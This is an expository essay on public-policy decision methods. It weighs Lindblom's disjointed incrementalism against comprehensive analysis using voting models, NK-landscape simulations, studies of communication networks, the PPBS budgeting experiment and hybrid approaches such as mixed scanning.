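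Callander's voters get stuck even though they consider every possible policy and reason perfectly about the odds, so this result is not evidence for comprehensive analysis. They get stuck because nobody can find out what an untried policy does without living under it, and each electorate cares only about its own next outcome. Later voters may learn a great deal from an experiment that goes badly for this year's voters, but this year's voters put no value on that. More patient voters get stuck less often, but it still happens sometimes unless they value the future as much as the present. A ministry or research council that takes a longer view than the electorate might therefore pay for small trials of policies that voters would never approve nationally.

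Callander also loosened some of the assumptions. If voters are unsure of the average slope, they experiment less boldly. If people stay at home when neither candidate appeals to them, a familiar policy has an advantage, because a risky one appeals to a narrower group. Disagreement between the candidates mostly encourages experimentation. In the version Callander published in 2011, uncertainty about what voters want improves policymaking over time, because it leaves candidates room to propose different policies, and a candidate whose ideal lies further from present conditions is more willing to keep searching. This is some support for Lindblom's view that partisans are useful. But in one case in the draft, disagreement does harm. Each candidate has a known policy close to his own ideal and is unwilling to risk the untried middle, even though the median voter would like to try it.

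Callander's model has one dimension, everybody observes outcomes perfectly, and the link between policy and outcome never changes. A real government that tightened monetary policy and saw inflation rise could not be sure whether its policy or an oil shock was the cause. Real searches are therefore probably more likely to stop early than those in the model, because some good policies will look bad by chance.

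### When choices depend on one another

Few policies vary along a single dimension. A city's traffic plan, for example, combines several choices, and the effect of each may depend on the others. The NK model represents such interactions. The biologist Stuart Kauffman developed it to study evolution, and management researchers later adopted it. In the model, a plan consists of N choices, each on or off. Each choice's contribution to the plan's score depends on its own setting and the settings of K other choices. The modeller draws these contributions at random between 0 and 1, and the score is their average. Researchers call the set of all plans and their scores a landscape, in which good plans are peaks.

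When K is 0, an analyst can settle each choice separately, and there is only one local optimum. When every choice depends on all the others, changing one redraws every choice's contribution to the score, so a plan's score doesn't help predict the scores of its neighbours. With 20 choices there are 1,048,576 plans. Each plan has 20 neighbours that differ from it in one choice, and if the scores are unrelated, it has a 1 in 21 chance of scoring higher than all of them. The landscape therefore has about 50,000 local optima, and an analyst who changes one choice at a time will soon stop at one of them.

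A city with just two choices shows how she gets trapped. One office looks after a congestion charge and another looks after extra buses.

| Charge | Extra buses | Charge office's score | Bus office's score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| On | Off | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| Off | On | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.30 |
| On | On | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.80 |

An analyst who judges by the average and changes one thing at a time never leaves the first row, because a charge without buses strands people and extra buses without a charge sit in traffic. Suppose instead that each office cares only about its own score. The charge office brings in the charge because its score rises from 0.5 to 0.6, even though the average falls to 0.35. The bus office, whose score is now 0.1, then adds buses and raises it to 0.7, which gives the city the best plan. Neither office intended this, and it happened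 only because the charge office ignored the harm it was doing.

*An Algorithm to find Superior Fitness on NK Landscapes under High Complexity* (Chanda and Yayavaram, 2020) tested the same idea on landscapes with 20 choices, divided into four groups. At each step, the program picked a choice at random and reversed it if this raised the total for its group, whatever happened to the other groups. It returned the best overall plan it found. Chanda and Yayavaram named the method "muddling through" in Lindblom's honour. They ran it from 100 starting points on each of 100 landscapes, for up to 10,000 steps each time, and compared it with four other methods, including ordinary local search.

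When each choice depended on eight or more others, muddling through found better plans than any rival method. It also ended further from its starting point, as a long series of single changes added up to plans quite unlike the original. When each choice depended on four or fewer others, it took many more steps to reach results that were no better and sometimes worse. Landscapes with so few dependencies have few peaks, and a searcher who attends to one group at a time can miss the routes to them.

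A follow-up, *Overcoming Complexity Catastrophe* (Chanda and Yayavaram, 2021), averaged results over 10,000 landscapes. As the number of other choices affecting each choice rose from 3 to 19, the quality of the plans that ordinary local search found fell by about 8 per cent, a decline Kauffman had called the complexity catastrophe. With the method in which groups take turns, quality fell by about 1 per cent. The new method does not run out of moves when choices are highly interdependent, since some group can nearly always find a change that suits it.

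Part of this advantage may come from searching for longer. Ordinary local search stops at the first peak, while the groups continue until they run out of steps. Neither paper makes the fairer comparison, with a local search that restarts from a new random plan whenever it gets stuck and uses the same number of steps.

The result also depends on two simplifying assumptions. The program can return to its best plan without penalty, but the residents of a real city would have had to live through the 0.35 while the bus office caught up. The program also tracks the overall score throughout, and the groups' selfishness works only because something keeps this total and picks the best plan at the end. In Lindblom's account nobody does this, and he doubted that any single scale could measure the total. The simulations therefore give stronger support to his claim that neglecting other people's concerns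 can help a group of decision-makers search than to his claim that nobody needs to see the whole.

Baumann and Siggelkow (2013), in *Dealing with Complexity*, studied the same trade-off differently. They had in mind the New Zealand team that designed a yacht for the America's Cup. The team first worked only on the hull, with a few very simple keels, and ignored the mast and sails. In the simulations, a design involves eight choices that all affect each other. Some teams try to improve the whole design from the start. Others begin with one choice, improve it while ignoring the rest, then add a second, and so on until they are considering all eight.

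Teams that widened their view one choice at a time reached 0.876 of the best possible score on average, against 0.860 for teams that considered everything from the beginning. They found the best design in 7.0 per cent of runs, against 5.4 per cent. The gain is modest, but it shows that seeing more of a problem from the start is not always better. A team that considers everything rejects any change that lowers the total score, so it stops at the first design it cannot immediately improve, even if a better one exists.

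Baumann and Siggelkow then varied the teams' habits to find out what produced the gain. The gain disappeared when teams added choices one at a time but always judged by the total score, so it came from neglecting the rest of the design. Teams that never went on to judge the whole design did significantly worse. The gain also shrank when teams could change two or three choices at once, and it could vanish when they were short of time. It was largest when teams started with the choices that influence many others and ended with those that many others influence. For a city, that might mean deciding where the railway goes before drawing up the bus timetable.

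The gradual teams needed more trials to achieve this gain, trying 51 designs on average while the others tried 13. Three teams that each considered the whole yacht from a different starting point would try about 40 designs in total, and by the redundancy formula at least one of them would find the best design up to 15 per cent of the time, more than double the gradual team's rate. Where every trial is expensive, several independent attempts may be a better use of money than one gradual attempt. If the work is all on paper, the comparison is less favourable to independent attempts, because the gradual team considers only part of the design in its early trials and its total effort is only about 17 per cent greater than that of one ordinary team.

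### How much should investigators tell one another?

Attempts are no longer independent once people see each other's results. Sharing results spreads good ideas, but it may also lead everyone to settle on the same idea before they have considered enough alternatives.

*The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (Lazer and Friedman, 2007) simulates 100 people who all face the same problem on an NK landscape. In each round, a person copies the best solution among the people he is connected to if it beats his own, and otherwise tries a small change. When everyone could see everyone else's solution, the group improved quickly and then stopped, because everyone had copied the same fairly good solution. Groups with fewer connections improved more slowly but found better solutions in the long run, because separate clusters kept working on different solutions.

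Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, found a similar pattern with a different mechanism. In his model, scientists choose between a familiar method with a known success rate and a new one that might be slightly better or slightly worse. Those who think the new method is better use it and share their results with the colleagues they are connected to. If the new method is better but everyone comes to think it is worse, nobody uses it, no more evidence appears, and the mistake becomes permanent. Well-connected groups reached agreement faster but were more often wrong, because one unlucky run of results could discourage everybody at once. Callander's voters abandon a good direction in a similar way.

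Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor's *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) tested how robust Zollman's result was. It found that limiting communication helped only under a narrow range of assumptions that make the problem especially hard to learn about, with few scientists, little data in each round and only a slight difference between the methods. If the old treatment cures 50 per cent of patients and the new one 51 per cent, for example, a trial of the new one on 100 patients will make it look worse than the old about 38 per cent of the time. With 10,000 patients this happens about 2 per cent of the time, so a well-connected group has few misleading results to spread.

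Experiments with people only partly support the simulations. *Collaborative learning in networks* reports 256 web-based experiments in which groups of 16 worked on a complex problem and saw one another's solutions through different networks. Groups that shared solutions did better on average than people working alone, as the simulations would suggest. But networks that spread information efficiently beat inefficient ones, even on problems designed to favour inefficiency. How much people explored depended on the network and on strategic considerations, rather than on a fixed rule of copying any neighbour who was ahead, so a simulation that assumes such a rule can get the effect of the network wrong.

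What people share seems to matter as much as how widely they share it. *Facts and Figuring* (Shore, Bernstein and Lazer, 2015) separated the search for information from the search for solutions in laboratory networks of 16 people. Tightly clustered groups gathered more varied information but came up with less varied theories. In a simulation in *Copy or collaborate* (2025), sparse networks do better when people mostly copy finished solutions, and dense networks do better when people mostly combine their different perspectives to work out something new. A group whose work is visible to everyone benefits from both copying and collaborating if its members collaborate first and copy later.

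According to the research abstracts on *Collective cognition*, constant contact between members raises the average quality of a group's answers but lowers the quality of its best one. Groups whose members saw each other's answers only intermittently also had a higher average, but their best answer was no worse. The best answer usually matters more than the average to policy analysts, since a government adopts one policy and can discard the rest.

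Suppose three institutes are studying how to reduce rent arrears. These results favour sharing the raw records of when arrears began as early and widely as possible, since such facts help every institute without committing any of them to a policy. The results also give some reason to keep draft recommendations private until each institute has its own. The evidence for this is weaker, because it comes mostly from simulations of copying, and the 256 web experiments point the other way. Keeping drafts private would matter least where the institutes have plenty of data and the options differ a lot.

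### From the models to a ministry

Searchers in these models make far more attempts than a ministry can. Chanda and Yayavaram allowed 1,000 steps in their second study, and the employment ministry, which gets one result a year, would need 1,000 years to make as many attempts. The simulations fit better where analysts can reject most options on paper, or where many governments search at the same time. If 250 towns each tried one policy a year for four years, they would run 1,000 trials. The towns would also start from different policies, which a single ministry's analysts cannot do. But a plan that works in a port may fail in a ski resort, so each trial would give the other towns less information than a step on a shared landscape gives the program.

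Most of the models also assume that everyone agrees on the score. When the charge office and the bus office hold different values, nobody can say that a plan worth 0.80 on average beats one worth 0.50. But the offices may not need an agreed score to move beyond the first row of their table. Introducing the charge and the buses together raises the charge office's score from 0.5 to 0.9 and the bus office's from 0.5 to 0.7. Each office would accept the package for its own reasons, and Lindblom regarded this kind of agreement as the test of a good policy. Bargaining over both measures at once also lets the offices skip the stage at which passengers are stranded.

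None of this will happen unless somebody proposes the package. An analyst who compares only options one small step from present policy will consider the charge and the buses separately, and correctly advise against both. If the package would leave the bus office worse off, say at 0.4, the charge office would also have to compensate it, perhaps with a share of the revenue. Each office would then need a fair idea of how much the other stood to gain.

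## When is comprehensive analysis better, and can the two be combined?

An analyst who compared only neighbouring options would have missed the city's best plan, a congestion charge combined with extra buses. She would have found it by working through every combination, provided she could predict what each would do. The two methods tend to produce different mistakes, so the choice between them depends on which mistakes are more likely in a given problem and how much harm they would do.

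| | Comprehensive method | Disjointed incrementalism |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge needed | Theory good enough to predict the effects of untried policies | Experience of policies close to the present one |
| Values | Ranked before the analyst looks at options | Worked out while choosing between particular policies |
| Typical mistake | A wrong premise that spoils the whole plan | A neglected harm, or a search that stops too early |
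| Correction | Mostly before the decision, by checking the analysis | Mostly afterwards, when results and complaints come in |
| Organisation | One body that sees all the parts | Many bodies with different interests and no coordinator |

Analysts can correct their mistakes before a decision only if they can trust their forecasts, and afterwards only if the mistakes show up soon and can still be put right, but some problems meet neither condition.

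### Size of change and depth of understanding

Braybrooke and Lindblom did not recommend their strategy for every decision. In their 1963 book, they sorted decisions by how large a change they would cause and how well the decision-makers understood the consequences.

| | Small change | Large change |
|---|---|---|
| Good understanding | Some administrative and technical decisions: the comprehensive method | Revolutionary and utopian decisions: no method |
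| Poor understanding | Ordinary incremental politics: disjointed incrementalism, among other methods | Wars, revolutions, crises and grand opportunities: no well-understood method |

Braybrooke and Lindblom reserved comprehensive analysis for small decisions that people understand well. For example, when a hospital decides how much blood to stock, its managers have records of daily demand and know how long blood keeps, and everyone agrees that running out is far worse than throwing some away. An analyst can therefore compare every plausible stock level and pick the best. Braybrooke and Lindblom thought that nobody, including revolutionaries, understood large social changes this well, so they suggested no method for large changes that are well understood. They had no method for wars and crises either, so a critic who objects that small comparisons were little use to Britain in June 1940 agrees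 with them.

The scheme is hard to apply because an analyst has to place her problem in a cell before she has studied it. In 1935 Australian officials imported about a hundred cane toads from Hawaii to eat the beetles that were damaging sugar cane. The change seemed small by any measure available at the time. The toads did little to control the beetles, but they spread across northern Australia and poisoned native animals that tried to eat them.

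*The Ambitions of Policy Design* (Dryzek and Ripley, 1988) turned this difficulty into a general objection. Incrementalists distrust social theory because it is weak, but an analyst needs a theory of what a step will do before she can tell whether it is small. Dryzek and Ripley cite the philosophers Robert Goodin and Ilmar Waldner on steps that turn out too big, and give the example of a short stretch of motorway that causes congestion on the roads leading to it. The government may then have to build a much larger network to relieve those roads.

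The objection is sound, but an analyst usually needs much less theory to recognise that a step might be dangerous than to forecast its results. She can suspect that a toad will breed, or that a motorway will attract traffic, without being able to predict how many toads or cars there will be.

### Steps too small to learn from

Goodin and Waldner's "Thinking Big, Thinking Small, and Not Thinking at All" (1979) attacked the idea that analysts can do without theory if they proceed by trial and error. As Dryzek and Ripley report the argument, an analyst with weak theory can't know which outside influences to control for in a trial or how long to wait before judging it a success or failure, and the trial may be too small to have any effect on its target. Suppose a ministry spends slightly more on job training and unemployment stays the same. The training may be useless, but it is also possible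 that the ministry spent too little, that a recession hid the benefit or that the trainees have not finished their courses.

Learning from small steps is hardest where there is a threshold, a level below which a measure achieves nothing useful. One example is the campaign against the screwworm, a fly whose larvae eat the living flesh of cattle. In the 1950s American scientists bred large numbers of male screwworms, sterilised them with radiation and released them. A female normally mates only once, so one that mates with a sterile male leaves no offspring. They eradicated the fly from the island of Curaçao in 1954, and from the south-eastern United States by the end of the decade.

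Suppose an island has a million wild females and a million wild males, the most it can support. Each female that mates with a fertile male leaves five daughters that survive to breed, as long as the island has room for them. If there are N wild males and S sterile ones, the share of females that mate with a fertile male is N/(N + S). The next generation therefore has

5N × N/(N + S)

females, up to the limit of a million, and as many males.

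| Sterile males released per generation | Share of matings that fail | Wild females after one generation | Wild females after seven generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 33% | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 75% | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 4,000,000 | 80% | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 5,000,000 | 83% | 833,000 | 0 |

If each million sterile males cost £200,000 and the flies go through 15 generations a year, releasing 500,000 per generation costs £1.5 million a year. After a year the analyst would find as many flies as before, and would have good reason to conclude that the method doesn't work and cancel it. If she instead raised the release by 500,000 males per generation each year, she would spend £54 million over eight years without reducing the number of flies, and would get rid of them in the ninth. Releasing 5 million per generation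 from the start would get rid of them in about six months for £7 million.

A comprehensive analyst who knew the formula would choose the large release. But she would also need to know that a female leaves five daughters. If the true number were seven, the flies would survive any release of up to 6 million, and she would have spent £7 million for nothing. Small steps fail when there is a threshold, but analysts may still not know enough to choose a large step that works.

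The cautious analyst has two better ways to learn. One is to count the eggs that fail to hatch. Even in her first year a third of the matings would fail, and she could infer from this that sterile males were competing successfully for mates. If she also estimated how fast the flies breed, she could work out how many more males she needed. The other is to limit the trial's area instead of its strength, by releasing sterile males at full density on one small island, as the scientists did. This would still be a cautious step, but it would not be the option closest to the present policy.

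Some projects cannot easily be tried on a small scale. Dryzek and Ripley cite the political scientist Paul Schulman, who noted that the American space programme needed a large commitment of resources to produce any results at all. But within that commitment, the engineers proceeded in steps. Astronauts orbited the Earth, practised docking and flew around the Moon before anyone landed on it. A government can thus make a non-incremental decision and carry it out through serial analysis.

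### Late, permanent and spreading harm

Serial analysis fails when effects are long delayed, even if every step has an effect. Suppose that an industry starts using a solvent that makes one worker in 500 seriously ill twenty years later, and that 50,000 new workers are exposed each year. Each year's intake will produce 100 cases, but none will appear for twenty years. By then 2,000 people will be ill or bound to become so, although analysts reviewing the solvent every year until then would have correctly found that nobody had fallen ill. Asbestos did similar harm, since the cancer most closely associated with it usually appears decades after exposure. With delays like these, analysts have to rely on evidence available before people fall ill, such as animal tests or the effects of similar chemicals.

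Some harms are obvious at once but permanent, such as flooding a valley or losing a species. An extra year of study is worth more before a decision that risks such harm than before setting a parking charge, because the harm cannot be undone. But if nobody understands the consequences well, a longer study may not reveal them, and it may be wiser to postpone the decision or find a reversible version of it.

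Linked effects can also spread faster than separate offices can respond. In August 2003, power lines in Ohio touched overgrown trees and shut down. Within hours, failures had spread across the electricity network and cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Local operators adjusting to one another could not have kept up. They needed common rules agreed beforehand and someone watching the whole network. Congress made reliability standards compulsory two years later.

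Organisation theorists had widely recommended decentralisation, disjointed incrementalism and market-like coordination for complex or uncertain problems. In *Explaining the Variable Utility of Disjointed Incrementalism*, Lustick (1980) set out four conditions that make this approach less useful than the alternatives, and argued that all four were implicit in the logic of muddling through. He used them to help explain why relatively centralised and planned organisations develop in certain kinds of complex environment. His argument is a more serious challenge than a list of failures because it means that complexity alone does not justify the strategy. An electricity network and a housing market are both complex, for example, but only in the network can a local fault disrupt half a continent before people have time to discuss a response.

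Lustick's claim is about relative usefulness, so under his conditions central planning may still work badly, only less badly than incrementalism. Knott and Miller (1981) responded in the same journal with *Comment on Lustick (Vol. 74, June 1980, pp. 342–53)*, and Lustick replied. According to *Assessing incrementalism*, Knott, Miller and Jay Verkuilen tested incremental decision-making under uncertainty in experiments in 2003.

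### Planning the whole budget

In the 1960s the United States government tried something close to comprehensive analysis with the Planning-Programming-Budgeting System (PPBS). Lindblom had observed in 1961 that members of Congress were torn between using the budget to control administrators in detail and using it to plan broad policy. The designers of PPBS wanted planning to be the budget's main purpose.

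Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, introduced the system at the Pentagon in 1961. His comptroller was Charles Hitch, the RAND economist who had made only modest claims about what formal methods could contribute to foreign policy. They grouped military spending by purpose as well as by service, so that they could compare the Air Force's missiles and bombers with the Navy's missile submarines as ways of deterring a nuclear attack. In August 1965 President Lyndon Johnson ordered civilian agencies to adopt the system too. The agencies had to group their activities into programmes by objective, write memoranda comparing ways of meeting each objective, forecast costs and results several years ahead, and carry out special studies of important questions.

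Some of the studies were impressive. In 1966 analysts at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare compared programmes against several diseases and causes of injury by their cost per death prevented. They estimated that preventing a death would cost about $87 through a campaign to persuade people to wear seat belts and about $43,000 through a programme against colorectal cancer. Separate offices would probably not have made this comparison, just as the railway and road safety departments never compared their budgets.

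The estimate for seat belts depended on guesses about how many people a campaign would persuade. In the early 1970s Leon Robertson and colleagues tested such messages on a cable television system with two separate cables. For nine months they showed seat-belt messages to households on only one cable, then observed drivers from both groups and found no difference in belt use. Other campaigns might succeed, but the most attractive figure in the 1966 study rested on an untested assumption that a modest trial could have checked.

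By 1971 the Nixon administration had stopped requiring civilian agencies to submit most of the documents, though the Defense Department kept its version for decades. Aaron Wildavsky, whose account of budgeting resembled Lindblom's, argued in 1969 that the system required calculations that no one could do. Others blamed the short deadlines, the shortage of trained analysts and the failure to connect the studies with the decisions of Congress, whose committees still voted money in the old categories. Agencies also had reason to use their memoranda to justify what they were already doing. Dryzek and Ripley describe this as a general problem in hierarchies, where subordinates release and slant information to make their own performance look good.

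PPBS is therefore an imperfect test of the comprehensive method. No agency ranked all its values or examined every option, and a government with more time and analysts might have done better. But anyone introducing the method into a large government will face deadlines, staff shortages and agencies that defend themselves, so the troubles of PPBS are reasonable evidence of how comprehensive analysis would work in practice. PPBS did best in its least comprehensive studies, which covered a few programmes with a single shared aim.

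Charles Schultze, who directed the Bureau of the Budget from 1965 to 1968, defended the system in *The Politics and Economics of Public Spending* (1968). He accepted much of Lindblom's description of politics, including the bargaining between advocates with different values. But he thought the bargainers often misunderstood what programmes cost or achieved, and that analysis could remove disagreements based on such mistakes. He wanted analysts to take part as "partisan efficiency advocates", arguing for results at a reasonable cost as other participants argue for farmers or cities.

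Lindblom could accept that role without changing his theory, since an efficiency advocate is another partisan, like the audit office that found the payment errors. He has better grounds for doubting the requirement to organise spending by objective. The National School Lunch Act of 1946, for example, aimed both to feed children and to increase demand for farm produce, so people who cared about only one of these aims could support the same programme. If officials classify it as a nutrition programme, analysts will compare it with other ways of feeding children and may leave out the benefit to farmers, which was why some people voted for it. Schultze could reply that taxpayers ought to know if school lunches are a poor way of helping farmers. He would be right, but the coalition supporting the programme might break up if it learned this, and children might then lose the lunches.

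### Good enough instead of best

Several authors have proposed procedures that fall between the two methods. Herbert Simon's satisficing is the simplest. The analyst sets a minimum level for each aim, examines options one at a time, and takes the first that reaches every level. She raises the levels if acceptable options are easy to find and lowers them if a reasonable search finds none.

Suppose a city needs at least 500 new homes within two years and can spend at most £40 million. Expanding the present programme would provide 300 homes, and converting empty offices would provide 450. Then an official learns that a bankrupt developer has left an estate half finished, and that the city could buy and complete it for £38 million, providing 520 homes. The city buys it and stops looking. It never has to decide how many pounds a home is worth. Simple incremental analysis would not have allowed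 a choice so far from present policy. But because the city stopped looking, it would miss a later option that provided 700 homes for £35 million.

*Dealing with uncertainty in strategic decision-making* (2015) advises military planners to identify the critical goals, which must be met for the result to be acceptable, and then choose the decision that achieves them over the widest range of surprise. Suppose a flood authority considers flooding more than 1,000 homes unacceptable, and the best forecast is a 40-centimetre rise in sea level. One wall would let 100 homes flood at that level but would fail the goal if the sea rose more than 50 centimetres. Another would let 400 homes flood at 40 centimetres but would meet the goal up to a rise of 80 centimetres. An analyst who optimised for the forecast would choose the first wall, and one who followed this rule would choose the second. The second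 analyst would not need to know how likely each rise was, which helps when nobody knows, but a planner who ignored the odds completely might pay a lot to protect against something that hardly ever happens.

### Choosing a method before choosing a policy

The Israeli political scientist Yehezkel Dror argued in 1964 that comparing small policy changes is enough only under three conditions: present policies are broadly satisfactory, the nature of the problem is not changing much, and the available means of dealing with it are not changing much either. The first condition agrees with the formal result that small steps do best where most possible changes would make things worse.

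Dror called his alternative an optimal model, though it is less demanding than the name suggests. In the 1964 version the analyst proceeds roughly as follows:

1. Clarify the values and objectives to some extent, along with the criteria for deciding.
2. Look for options, including new ones, by studying theory and the experience of other places.
3. Roughly estimate what the options would achieve, and decide whether to minimise risk or to innovate.
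4. To minimise risk, compare small changes as Lindblom recommended. To innovate, set a time horizon and use knowledge and intuition to identify the main results that each option would have within it.
5. Settle on a policy through full and frank discussion of the earlier steps.

The analyst also has to decide whether the problem is important enough to deserve a more thorough study, and to arrange to learn from the results. In *Public Policymaking Reexamined* (1968), Dror expanded the model to eighteen phases, several of which concern how a government should design its policymaking system. The model could work well for a country whose pension system is slowly running out of money, because the third step forces officials to ask whether another small adjustment will do. But it leaves most of the hard judgements to them. It doesn't specify how rough an estimate can be, and a hurried official who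 wants to avoid trouble can justify his caution as a decision to minimise risk.

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni gave a clearer account of how to divide an analyst's time. In his 1967 article on "mixed scanning", he imagines a worldwide weather observation system with two cameras. One covers the whole sky without much detail, and the other looks closely at areas where the first has shown something that needs attention. Comprehensive analysis would be like photographing the whole sky in detail, and incrementalism like looking only where similar weather had formed in the recent past.

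The city with 15,625 possible traffic plans shows how mixed scanning works. An analyst with three weeks can make 120 predictions, which is enough to study the 12 plans closest to the present one for all ten consequences. If she scans first, she can pick 30 widely scattered plans and predict only two important consequences of each, such as journey times and cost, which takes 60 predictions. She rejects any plan with a crippling objection, such as a price the city couldn't pay. She then chooses the most promising region and uses the other 60 predictions to examine six plans there for all ten consequences. This also takes three weeks, but she is much more likely to find a package of a charge and extra buses. The risk is that a plan with terrible effects on air quality will get through the first scan, or that a good plan will look poor on the two consequences she chose.

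Etzioni also distinguished fundamental decisions from incremental ones, arguing that large decisions create the setting for small ones. His evidence included American defence spending, which rose from about 5 to about 10 per cent of national output between 1950 and 1951, at the start of the Korean War, and then stayed near that level for the rest of the decade. A researcher who looked only at the later years would see a good example of incremental budgeting and miss the decision that had set the level. But fundamental decisions are hard to recognise in advance, as with the first stretch of motorway, which looked like an incremental decision.

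### Being ready for mistakes

Edward Woodhouse and David Collingridge stayed closer to Lindblom. They thought incrementalism lacked advice on how to do it well, and they proposed "intelligent trial and error" as a supplement. Disjointed incrementalism explains why mistakes are inevitable, and their proposal aims to ensure that those mistakes do little damage, are easy to see and can be reversed. An analyst takes precautions against the worst outcomes before trying anything, prefers options that leave room to change course, actively looks for bad news, and relaxes or tightens the precautions as the evidence comes in.

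Scientists handled the early genetic engineering of bacteria in much this way. At a 1975 meeting at Asilomar in California, they agreed on precautions for experiments that combined genes from different species, although nobody had yet shown any harm. The US National Institutes of Health issued strict guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them a few years later, as tests and experience suggested that the dangers were smaller than people had feared. American nuclear power developed differently. In 1966 the Tennessee Valley Authority ordered reactors of more than 1,000 megawatts each, when no commercial reactor operating in the country produced a third as much. Utilities committed billions of dollars to large designs before engineers could learn from the smaller ones.

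Flexibility usually costs extra, and a calculation can show when it is worth the price. Suppose forecasters expect a region to need another 1,000 megawatts in eight years. One large power station would cost £2 billion. Ten small ones would cost £240 million each, or £2.4 billion, but the power company could build them one at a time as demand grew. If demand grew by only 400 megawatts, the company would need just four, at a cost of £960 million. If p is the chance of such a shortfall, the small stations would cost £2.4 billion − £1.44 billion × p on average, which is less than the large station if p is above about 28 per cent. Forecasts made eight years ahead are often wrong by this much, so the case for flexibility is strong, but it depends on the odds and the extra cost.

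Intelligent trial and error deals better with delay and irreversible harm than the 1963 strategy does, because its users think about the worst outcomes before they act. This requires theory and imagination, which the 1963 strategy was supposed to make less necessary. Intelligent trial and error also deals poorly with thresholds. Under a flexible approach that starts small and expands only after good results, the sterile-fly programme would have been cancelled in its first year.

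Karl Popper's "piecemeal social engineering" predates all these proposals. Dryzek and Ripley call it "a thinking person's incrementalism", because each policy is meant both to relieve a problem and to test the theory behind it. If the theory survives, the government extends the policy; otherwise it tries another direction. Popper also insisted that everyone, expert or not, should be able to criticise the policy and its effects, since weak theories produce surprises in unexpected places.

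Dryzek and Ripley kept Popper's demand for criticism but dropped his preference for small steps. They argued that a policy's size matters less than whether people can openly challenge its factual claims and its aims. If a government allows argument about facts but not aims, it can discover that its housing programme is failing, but not that people never wanted the housing. If it allows argument only about aims, it may have what Dryzek and Ripley call "good intentions" without knowing whether its policy works. They thought that closing both debates could be disastrous. Their argument is a useful correction to judging policies by size alone, but size still matters when something goes wrong, because a government that has built a dam cannot try again, however openly it debated the plan.

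### Taking the two methods apart

All these proposals treat the comprehensive method and disjointed incrementalism as two fixed packages, with a third package between them. Jonathan Bendor argued that the parts matter more than the packages. In his 2015 essay he called the 1959 article "a spent intellectual force" in public administration, and agreed with Woodhouse and Collingridge's earlier complaint that incrementalism had never produced a lively research tradition. Applied fields still use parts of disjointed incrementalism, often combined with optimisation, though the package as a whole has fallen out of use.

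Bendor also judged Lindblom's criticism of the comprehensive method separately from his case for disjointed incrementalism. He thought the criticism had held up well, because the evidence that people have limited cognitive capacity and that conflicting preferences shape policy had grown stronger since 1959. He was less sure about the case for the alternative. Someone who accepts the criticism can therefore still prefer mixed scanning or a well-designed trial to comparing small policy changes.

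Stanford GSB illustrates Bendor's alternative with a hypothetical hospital whose patients keep missing appointments. The hospital starts with a team from different backgrounds, such as an administrator, a statistician and a doctor, and later adds a patient and a receptionist. The team splits the problem into parts, and separate groups survey patients, examine the reminders, look into why patients stop coming, and study what other hospitals have done. They find that reminders work better 24 hours before an appointment than 72, and that many patients have no reliable childcare. The hospital changes the reminders and offers drop-in childcare, an idea it borrows from exercise clubs.

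Moving the reminder by two days is a typical product of local search. The childcare is a much larger change, but the team can judge it fairly well because other organisations already provide it. Dahl and Lindblom made room for such cases in 1953, when they allowed larger adjustments with familiar consequences. Dividing the work among groups on one team, with a shared aim and someone to put the results together, is closer to the comprehensive method than to the scattered analysts described in 1963. Bendor described combining the two methods in biological terms: "Subroutines from each approach can cross-breed and produce viable offspring." The case here is invented, so it can explain the combined approach but can't show that it works.

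Engineers and planners routinely use one such hybrid, though few of them would connect it with Lindblom. A reservoir manager has to decide each month how much water to release for farms and power stations, without knowing how much rain will fall. A program calculates the best schedule for the next twelve months from the current forecasts. The manager carries out only the first month, measures the water level and runs the program again with new forecasts. Each calculation is comprehensive within the limits of the model, and the monthly revision is serial analysis. The revisions correct errors in the rainfall forecast before they build up, but an error in the model itself, such as leaving out the fish downstream, will remain unless someone else points it out.

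The manager also needs an agreed score, because the program can't identify the best schedule until somebody decides how much a farmer's water is worth compared with a household's electricity. Operations researchers often work for a single organisation that can settle such questions, which may partly explain why the components have done so well in their field. A legislature seldom settles them for long. An analyst working for one can still use the monthly revision, but she will have to show the members several schedules, calculated with different weights, and leave them to argue over which to choose.

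## Does the strategy protect the status quo and the powerful?

An analyst who compares only options close to present policy will not recommend anything far from it, so critics have accused the strategy of favouring existing arrangements, whatever they are. Other critics object to dividing the work among many organisations. Those with money and staff can study more problems and press their case harder, so mutual adjustment may mostly produce what they want. Either charge could be true without the other. A government might change its tax laws quickly, by small steps that all benefit its richest citizens, and a country whose citizens had equal influence might still change very slowly.

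### Size of step times frequency

Yehezkel Dror made the first charge, that the strategy protects the status quo, in "Muddling Through—'Science' or Inertia?", his 1964 reply to Lindblom. Dror accepted that comparing small changes is enough when conditions are stable and present policies are broadly satisfactory. But he thought the main effect of Lindblom's article would be to strengthen the "pro-inertia and anti-innovation forces" found in every organisation. Officials who already disliked change could now cite a Yale professor in support, though nobody has shown how many used the article in this way.

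Lindblom replied in "Still Muddling, Not Yet Through" (1979) that the speed of change is the size of each step multiplied by how often steps are taken. Small steps arouse less opposition, so a government can take them more often. For example, raising a £200 weekly pension by 3 per cent a year for eight years would bring it to about £253, while a single 20 per cent rise would bring it to £240.

| | Weekly pension in the eighth year | Total paid to one pensioner over eight years |
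|---|---|---|
| Eight yearly rises of 3 per cent | £253 (up 27 per cent) | £95,300 |
| One rise of 20 per cent, at the start of the first year | £240 | £99,800 |
| One rise of 20 per cent, at the start of the fifth year | £240 | £91,500 |

The small rises overtake the large one in the seventh year. But the large rise gives the pensioner more money in total if it comes by the start of the third year. Lindblom's argument therefore depends on how long people would have to wait for the large reform, and he expected the wait to be long.

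The argument also assumes that the steps continue in the same direction. Four rises of 3 per cent followed by four cuts of 3 per cent would leave the pension almost where it began. Eight rises of 3 per cent would not let pensioners buy more if prices rose at the same rate. A policy can also change when the government does nothing. Congress left the American federal minimum wage at $7.25 an hour from 2009 to 2025, and rising prices cut what it could buy by about a third.

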